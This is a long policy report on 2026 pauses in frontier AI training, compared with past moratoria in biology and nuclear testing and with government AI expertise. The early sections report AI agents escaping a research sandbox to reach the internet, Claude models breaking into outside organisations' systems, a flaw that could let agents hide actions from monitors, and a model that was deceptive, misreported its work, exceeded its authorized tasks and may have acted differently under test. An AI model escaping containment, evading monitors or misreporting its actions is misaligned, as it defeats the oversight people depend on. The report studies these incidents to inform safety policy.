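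The escape also tested the measures OpenAI had taken in August. Detection had much improved. Qianlong reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, whereas in July OpenAI took about a week after the attack's peak to trace it to its own agents. Containment had not improved enough, since the agent reached the internet about a month after OpenAI described its new network controls.

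OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments. They found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February but had not released a new version.

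These findings are the best evidence that a short pause can be useful. OpenAI found serious holes that it had missed in August, some of which also affected people outside the company. It could have searched for them without pausing, but its most capable models would have kept training in a leaky environment during the search.

The September pause is over. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has abandoned the run in which the agent escaped, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

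OpenAI counts the 11 days from September 20, when it stopped that one run. If it did not decide on the wider halt until September 25, as the Associated Press reported, most of the affected work stopped for about six days.

### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, in the middle of this pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

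OpenAI made a real commercial sacrifice by scrapping the release the day before its annual developer conference. But customers still had new OpenAI models to use. The company had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

By November 18 OpenAI was describing such decisions as routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company accepts that these reviews slow releases, but releases have continued.

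### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic stopped some training after its Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. It found the intrusions by checking more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs, Qianlong reports. It then suspended outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

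Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection for its model weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy) and better alignment before it trained the next generation. No incident had prompted the delay. If the company is still not satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

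Mynavi News gives the fullest account of what Anthropic is doing during the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training and inference, and is reviewing its training environments and pretraining data. The delay covers only pretraining, and small-scale research continues.

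Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" and says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his figures, if Chinese developers kept working at full speed and the delay carried through to the finished model, Anthropic would give up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead. That is a real concession, but companies could not repeat it many times without losing the lead.

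The effect of the delay also depends on how fast Anthropic is making progress. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. Waiting therefore loses it more progress than it would have a year ago, but it will also need less time to catch up.

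Anthropic is separately testing a waiting period for any model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training ends, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security research if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model. By the earlier formula for Amodei's proposed legal wait, 14 days would delay the next model by only a week if the new model doubled the pace of research, and by just over a day if it sped research up by a tenth.

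### Would the pauses survive competition?

So far the companies have lost little that outsiders can see by pausing. On July 20, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Over the 73 days from then to October 1, it stopped reinforcement learning on its top models for about 20 to 25 days, but it still released Astra, Sol and Luna in September alone. The pauses may have delayed later models more, since work on those three was probably nearly finished.

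Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But investors may have been responding to other news in the same essay. Amodei also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, built faster with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

OpenAI may also have found it easier to stop training because it was short of computing power. In September so many people were using Astra that the company suspended new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Some chips not needed for training can serve customers instead. A company with spare chips and a rival about to overtake it would be under much more pressure to keep training.

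No company has yet faced that test over a long pause. The longest pause with a stated length is Anthropic's, which is set to last six weeks and has not finished. Altman told OpenAI staff in September that he might try to arrange a joint voluntary pause with rival labs, but Siddiqui reports that agreement could be hard to reach. The companies that paused in 2026 each decided separately and set their own terms.

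### What could outsiders check?

OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23. For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements could have believed the pause was still in force. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have been idle three weeks longer than necessary, or would have started to suspect cheating.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups with special access, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

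Anthropic's delay is hard to check for a different reason. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and be spending the next six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule this out without seeing its original schedule and how it is using its chips. A third commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure is a reasonable deterrent against an outright lie, but a weaker one against describing a normal gap between training runs as a sacrifice.

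## What did research moratoria in other fields achieve?

The AI companies' pauses are too recent and too short to show how a moratorium holds up over time. Scientists and governments halted risky work in biology and nuclear weapons long enough ago to see the results.

### The gene-splicing pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They could then put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that some feared could cause cancer in people, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned him to object. Berg at first dismissed the warning, but he talked it over with friends and dropped the experiment a few months later, according to *The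 Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

Berg's restraint did not bind other scientists. By October 1973 one of his students, John Morrow, had put frog DNA into bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were from outside Berg's laboratory. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg heard about the experiment only afterwards. It showed that bacteria could copy genes from almost any source, including dangerous genes.

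Berg and ten colleagues, acting for the US National Academy of Sciences, responded in July 1974 with a published letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where their strain had neither.
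- Linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

For other animal DNA, such as Morrow's frog genes, they asked only for care. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The list was short and concrete enough that a biologist could tell before starting whether an experiment was on it, whereas an AI lab could not tell in advance whether a system would be "more powerful than GPT-4". The signers said the halt should last until researchers better understood the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They wanted an international meeting early the next year to discuss the question.

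Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It is hard to be certain of that because nobody inspected laboratories. But it is plausible, since the technique was new, the halt was short, and scientists gain little from experiments they cannot publish.

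In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and lifted most of the seven-month-old moratorium. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the terms. Most experiments could proceed if the containment matched the estimated risk. Precautions ranged from lab coats and no eating at the bench for the safest work to air locks, treated exhaust air and a shower on the way out for the most dangerous. Researchers would also use bacteria designed to survive poorly outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably cause no harm. The scientists kept a few experiments on hold, including copying toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous germs.

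The scientists still knew very little about the hazard. Berg and colleagues conceded that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from higher organisms could infect people or animals. But the scientists now had a way to contain mistakes, which met the other half of their condition for ending the pause. The idea of deliberately building weakened bacteria took hold at the meeting itself, so the pause gave the field a containment method it had lacked.

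### An expert committee writes the rules

The 1974 letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of this research, to set up an expert committee. The NIH did so that October, according to the National Academies. After Asilomar, the committee spent months arguing over three versions of detailed guidelines. The final rules, which NIH (1976) issued on June 23, 1976, were stricter than the Asilomar terms.

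The guidelines bound only the NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. The NIH had few or no inspectors, but it could cut off the grants of researchers who broke the rules. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to their own grantees, and most companies chose to follow them.

Donald Fredrickson had barely heard of the enzymes that made recombinant DNA research possible when he became NIH director in 1975. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that by the spring of 1976, a little over a year after scientists reached an informal agreement at Asilomar, the promises they made there "were losing their hold on the scientists". He published the guidelines before finishing the environmental review that the law seemed to require, because he thought waiting would be worse.

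The rules needed revising within six months. Fredrickson attributes this partly to the committee's molecular biologists not bringing in enough experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. The guidelines also had no procedure for changing them, and a new version took effect only after 30 months of hearings, lawsuits and departmental reviews. Meanwhile, scientists had to follow restrictions that many already thought pointless. The British, by contrast, had written minimum rules and let them develop case by case.

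Once the NIH had a procedure, it relaxed the rules quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the agency lowered containment requirements for many experiments in January 1980, relaxed the requirements further that November, and in July 1981 exempted the laboratory strain that about 80 per cent of studies used. Members of Congress had meanwhile introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, including one for a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but none passed.

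No new epidemic germ has escaped by accident in three decades of this work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. This is weak evidence that the pause prevented a disaster, because none followed when the NIH relaxed the rules either. The hazard was probably smaller than Berg had feared. The better argument for the pause is that nobody knew this in 1974, and that seven months was a short time to spend finding a safer way to work.

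### Patents, a broken rule and a way round

Commercial interests were already changing the field during the pause. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their methods. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Yi reports that Berg worried the quarrel would derail the safety talks. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Cohen defended the patent by arguing that Stanford could require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines.

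Laboratories were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin. In January 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the results before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

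Genentech found a legal way around the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were strictest about natural DNA from higher organisms because it might contain hidden viruses. The company had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, which kept it out of the restricted category, and in 1978 it won the race to produce human insulin in bacteria. This was arguably a good result, since an artificial gene did avoid the danger. An AI developer can similarly stay under a compute threshold by getting more capability out of less computation, but this doesn't make its model safer.

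### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, said the new technique was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. A working group had asked for a statement supporting a treaty to ban military use. According to Cobb, the organisers left it out because some participants objected on grounds of free inquiry.

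States were dealing with weapons separately. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the conference. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had already started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, continued it after joining. The scientists who stopped work in 1974 were therefore not the people most likely to do deliberate harm.

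The public was also absent from the discussions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that by reducing the question to laboratory accidents, the scientists decided for everyone which risks counted. They did not discuss the deliberate release of modified organisms, the ownership of genes or the effects on farmers, all of which later became issues in the long fights over genetically modified crops.

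The criticism that the meeting left people out is fair, but a wider meeting might have agreed on nothing. The participants could not settle the weapons question even among themselves. They reached an answer in less than four days by asking only how to do the experiments safely. Fredrickson then spent several years dealing with the people they had left out, which took between a third and a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and set up its own committee to review experiments. When the health secretary widened the NIH committee in 1978, six of its 14 new members were not biologists, and Fredrickson came to think that this change had calmed the controversy.

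### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities, became controversial in 2011, when Dutch and American laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 and kept it for a year.

The government intervened in 2014 after a series of accidents in its own laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On October 17 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread between them through the air. It asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

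The pause stopped about 20 NIH projects at first, and the agency later exempted roughly half of them. In some of these, researchers were trying to adapt the MERS virus to mice so they could test drugs and vaccines. That work fitted the definition but was not what most critics had in mind.

Officials could check what researchers proposed and reported, but they rarely saw what happened at the bench. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover planned experiments with bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which it was funding through an American non-profit called EcoHealth Alliance. It attached a condition: the researchers had to stop and report at once if the altered viruses grew much better than the originals. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. (The viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused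 the pandemic.)

The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department adopted a review system. Before an agency could fund a project expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced virus capable of causing a pandemic, a panel would weigh the project's risks and benefits. But the funding agencies decided which projects to send to the panel, and in the first five years they sent only a few.

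The argument then started again. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and ended it for such work in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight. That summer the NIH flagged about 40 projects for possible suspension, including research on tuberculosis. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the deadline.

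The first pause produced a procedure but no lasting agreement about which experiments were too dangerous. A second pause followed less than eight years after the first ended, and its scope was disputed too. The Ban Act may face the same problem, because its pause would end when a new department had "clear rules", which the department could write without settling which AI development is too dangerous.

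### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing on March 31, 1958, just after it had finished a series of tests and while the Americans were preparing one. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would open in Geneva. Both sides hurried to finish their tests before stopping. The United States carried out 77 in 1958, compared with 32 the year before, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November. Both countries and Britain then stopped testing.

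The nuclear test moratorium had no signed text and no inspectors. Each side could detect large explosions in the air from far away by their fallout and pressure waves. Small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and new American data soon suggested that this was even more difficult than the experts at Geneva had thought. American weapons scientists also continued secret experiments that released only tiny amounts of nuclear energy, on the view that these did not count as tests.

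The moratorium on nuclear testing weakened before it ended. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever. Nobody can prepare a series like that in two days, so much of the preparation must have taken place during the moratorium.

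The 1958–1961 moratorium on nuclear testing is the closest historical match for the overhang that worries critics of an AI pause. It stopped test explosions, but the design laboratories stayed open and had nearly three years of ideas to try out when it ended. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Their talks had stalled over inspections. Early that year, the Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept three. The treaty avoided this dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without inspections. It still allowed underground tests. The ban sharply reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. More than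 two thirds of all nuclear tests have taken place since, most of them underground.

An AI treaty that covered only what governments can easily check, such as huge training runs, would probably have a similar effect, because developers would put more effort into algorithms and smaller runs.

### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR-Cas9, a tool from the early 2010s, made it cheap and fairly easy to change DNA at a chosen point. Using it on an embryo would change every cell of the resulting child, who could pass the changes on. In January 2015, 40 years after Asilomar, a group of biologists and ethicists that included Berg and Baltimore met in Napa, California, to discuss this. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) describes how they then called for a worldwide moratorium. They wanted to prevent the birth of edited children but let laboratory research continue.

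An international summit that December added an exit condition, saying it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus". The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence uses very similar wording. The summit's condition did not last long. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight, and it did not require consensus.

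In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no clear penalties. After an international outcry, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

A contributor to *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks that an easy tool makes it more likely that someone on the fringes of science, who has not absorbed its norms, will use it. Asilomar is a weak guide for that situation because it relied on a small community whose members knew one another. He Jiankui only partly fits the description, since he had trained at two leading American universities and several American scientists knew about his plans. Some told him not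 to go ahead, but none of them exposed him in time. This should worry anyone who expects an employee to reveal a fake AI pause, because employees who disapprove of the deception may also keep quiet.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a more formal moratorium. Each government would promise not to allow the birth of gene-edited children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could decide for itself to allow it, if it gave notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home. Governments never jointly adopted the plan, though many countries forbid the practice in their own laws. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for it. In 2025, three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests they did not think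 the existing restraints were enough.

Still, edited births appear to be very rare. National laws, the example of He's prison sentence, and a lack of demand probably explain more of this than the appeals do. Demand is low because most parents who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened.

### How does frontier AI compare?

| Case | Who could do the work | Commercial stakes | How visible it was | Agreement on the hazard |
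|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small but growing number of laboratories | Small, then rising fast | Low until publication | Weak, but most accepted a short halt |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | A few specialised laboratories | Small | Low, though funders saw the proposals | Virologists sharply divided |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three states, then four | Small, but huge military stakes | High in the air, low underground | Broad on fallout |
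| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Potentially many fertility clinics | Small so far | Low until a birth | Broad on safety, weaker on ethics |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Very large | High for big training runs, low for research | Wide disagreement |

AI today looks most like nuclear testing in the number of actors involved. One determined scientist with a clinic could break the moratorium on edited babies, but nobody can train a frontier model alone. This gives an AI pause an advantage that the biologists did not have, though better algorithms will shrink it.

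The biggest difference is money. Genentech's first large investment, in 1976, was $100,000. The chips in a cluster big enough to train a frontier model cost about $3 billion, and the companies that own them have investors waiting for a return. The biologists of 1974 gave up a few months of experiments and perhaps some priority over rivals. When insulin offered a chance of profit, one laboratory broke the rules within seven months of their publication. Restraint that depends on professional reputation is therefore unlikely to hold for long among AI companies, whatever their leaders intend.

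In biology, governments relied mainly on withholding grants, which is how the NIH could enforce its guidelines and the White House its pause. This will not work on frontier AI developers, because they pay for their own research. A government would need a statute, or control over something they cannot do without, such as chips.

Researchers can accept a moratorium without agreeing about the hazard. Many molecular biologists thought Berg's fears were exaggerated, but they went along with him because he asked for little and said when the moratorium would end. A longer or broader halt needs enforcement or more agreement. AI researchers disagree at least as much as the biologists did, so they might accept a pause of a few months on a well-defined activity much more readily than an open-ended one.

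The lessons about a pause's timing and the rules that follow it probably apply best to AI. Voluntary restraint had begun to weaken a little over a year after Asilomar, and the nuclear powers' restraint lasted less than three years. The biologists managed the move from a pause to rules well because the NIH committee was already at work when the pause ended, while the nuclear powers had no treaty in place when their pause collapsed. Anyone planning an AI pause should probably start drafting the permanent rules before it begins, and include a procedure for changing them. Announcing the start date months ahead would encourage a rush like the one to conduct nuclear tests in 1958.

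The way the 1974 pause ended will be harder to copy. Biologists could resume because weakened bacteria provided a second safeguard that did not depend on anyone's vigilance, and later evidence allowed the NIH to relax the rules. Unlike bacteria, OpenAI's agents looked for gaps in their containment and found them, and Astra may have behaved differently when it was being tested. Researchers could therefore gather reassuring evidence about an AI model for years and still not know how much of it to believe.

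## Why do regulators lack AI expertise, and does it matter?

Whoever decides when a pause can end, or whether a model is safe to release if there is no pause, will have to judge test results that could be misleading. Few governments employ many people who can do this. Much of the shortage is due to low pay and slow hiring, and it makes officials dependent on the companies they oversee. But in 2026 the US government also ignored the experts it already had, so hiring more would solve only part of the problem.

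### The argument for in-house experts

A developer knows what went into its model, how the model did in internal tests and what its own staff already use it for, while overseers know only what the developer chooses to share and what they can discover by testing the model themselves. An official without technical training will struggle to notice which tests the developer left out or tell whether a good score means much.

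Officials without AI expertise can easily misread tests of AI agents. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). An official who is told that an agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time therefore has to know to ask how the testers measured success.

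People who write rules without enough technical knowledge also make avoidable mistakes. Because the power test in Sanders's data centre bill does not mention AI, the bill could halt work on a weather-forecasting supercomputer. Experts can make such mistakes too if they specialise in the wrong field. The molecular biologists who wrote the NIH's 1976 guidelines knew too little about infection, and the rules needed revising within six months. An AI regulator would need specialists in cybersecurity and biology as well as machine learning.

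Governments could leave the testing to independent firms, as Amodei and Altman have partly encouraged them to do. But the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Officials would also need to know which firms were competent. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have CAISI license and oversee outside auditors, which it could hardly do without auditing skills of its own.

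### Who explains AI to Congress?

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff often come to him knowing only that "my boss wants to do something on AI". He sees a shortage of technical talent, especially on the right, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

Regulators who lack their own experts rely on company briefings. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. Together, that is nearly five times CAISI's annual appropriation, although Meta and Google lobby on much besides AI. A briefing can be accurate and still serve the company that gives it. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and a direct interest in the rules on chip sales. Most plans for enforcing a pause depend on those chips.

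The gap matters more in the United States than it would in a parliamentary system. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, points out that civil servants elsewhere develop more of the policy, while Congress writes American laws itself. Congress abolished its own Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing". Germany kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

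Outside groups also place technologists in congressional offices on temporary fellowships. Some critics object that these programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kosar likes the fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't hire technologists itself.

### Eighteen months is a long time

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Recent estimates suggest that the time horizon doubles about every four months. If a government needs 18 months to hire specialists and write a rule, the horizon will double 4.5 times before the rule takes effect:

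2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the hiring began, its successors could do 23-hour tasks by the time the hiring ended. The NIH took 30 months to put its revised guidelines into effect. At the same rate, the length of tasks models can do would grow about 180-fold in that time.

These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which would mean a sixfold increase in 18 months, while a doubling time of three months would mean a 64-fold increase. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model can persuade people or help make a biological weapon. METR has too few very long tasks to measure the latest models well. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long is not necessarily 23 times more dangerous, or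 reliable enough to trust with those tasks.

Some rules will go out of date much faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents could last for years, while a rule that names a particular test might be useless within months. Experts can keep the tests current after a law passes, if the law allows it, but they cannot make Congress pass laws faster.

### Why do experts work elsewhere?

The most obvious reason is pay. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists new AI research scientists at CAISI at $143,913 or $169,279 a year, depending on grade. Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management, in a column published by The Korea Times, doubts that a researcher who earns $1.5 million will take a $150,000 government job without some other attraction. If CAISI paid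 $1.5 million per researcher, its $10 million appropriation would cover six researchers and leave $1 million for everything else.

The British government doesn't pay much more. *Research Scientist, AISI*, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, offers £85,000 to £135,000. The top of that range is about $181,000 at $1.34 to the pound, 7 per cent above NIST's higher grade. The institute has exemptions from the usual civil service pay limits, and its pay is more competitive in London, where AI salaries are generally lower than in San Francisco. But many of its staff took a pay cut to join, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. So a government can recruit good people for less than they could earn elsewhere if they think the work is worth doing.

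Hiring is also slow. US agencies have typically taken around 100 days to fill a job, and a top-secret clearance has recently added about eight months. If the clearance process starts only after the job is filled, a new expert begins secret work about 11 months after the agency starts recruiting. NIST's request would create 34 posts at CAISI but, allowing for some of this delay, budgets for only 25 full-time workers in the first year.

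Security clearances matter because some of the government's AI work is secret, including the test that determines which models Trump's June order covers. American clearances normally require US citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers. In Britain, an advertisement for a frontier AI post, reposted by Jobijoba, lists a clearance that requires at least two years' residence in the UK.

AI researchers who leave industry for government may also have to give up company shares, which can be worth millions, and they usually lose any shares they have not yet fully earned. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, with exceptions for small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares when the matter concerns a particular company. The rule deters the people CAISI most needs, but without it, officials could be testing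 models whose success affects their own wealth.

Federal job cuts probably made this worse, though it is unclear by how much. Mukunda says that Musk's cost-cutting drive pushed out many of the government's most experienced people and that much of CAISI's technical staff has gone. NIST's figures are more mixed. Posts in its main research account fell from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026 (about 8 per cent), but planned work rose from 2,218 to 2,281 full-time equivalents, which suggests that many of the lost posts were vacant. Posts in its AI programme grew from 81 to 93. These totals don't show how many experienced people were replaced by beginners.

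### How do the British and American institutes compare?

Press reports differ on how much larger the British institute's budget is than CAISI's. The Associated Press says it is about eight times as large, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says almost six times. The Mint column compares £66 million with $10 million, a ratio of nearly nine to one.

The reports seem to differ mainly in what they count as CAISI's funding. At $1.34 to the pound, the UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million.

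| What counts as CAISI's budget | Amount | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside by Congress for 2026 | $10 million | 8.8 |
| NIST's base figure for CAISI | $11 million | 8.0 |
| The $10 million plus half of a two-year loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| NIST's request for 2027 | $27 million | 3.3 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the loan from a federal technology fund is temporary and the requested amount is only a proposal. The $10 million is a maximum, since the congressional statement that accompanied the spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, says "up to" that amount. The British budget may also cover more than testing, since the AI Security Institute gives outside researchers grants worth more than £15 million in total.

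The gap is smaller in some other respects.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Total staff less than a third of UK AISI's |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary, including before release |
| Models tested | More than 30 | No total published in its budget request |
| Published findings | A report on frontier AI trends, plus findings in developers' own documents | Reports on Chinese models, until the administration stopped publication in June 2026 |
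| Power over developers | None | None |

The British figures for staff and models come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and the staff comparison comes from Transformer.

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. This suggests that CAISI finds fewer vulnerabilities, but developers decide what goes into those documents, and CAISI may have reported problems privately. Transformer also says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. CAISI seems to be limited more by its size and what it is allowed to do than by the quality of its staff.

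Both parties in Congress want to give CAISI more resources. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law, so that an administration could not abolish it on its own, and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more money and wants experts to come for "tours of duty". The bill will lapse in early January unless it passes by then.

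The administration itself asked for $16 million more for CAISI for 2027. With that money, CAISI would aim to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, instead of four and five. The administration set even the lower targets before it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### The Mythos and Fable block

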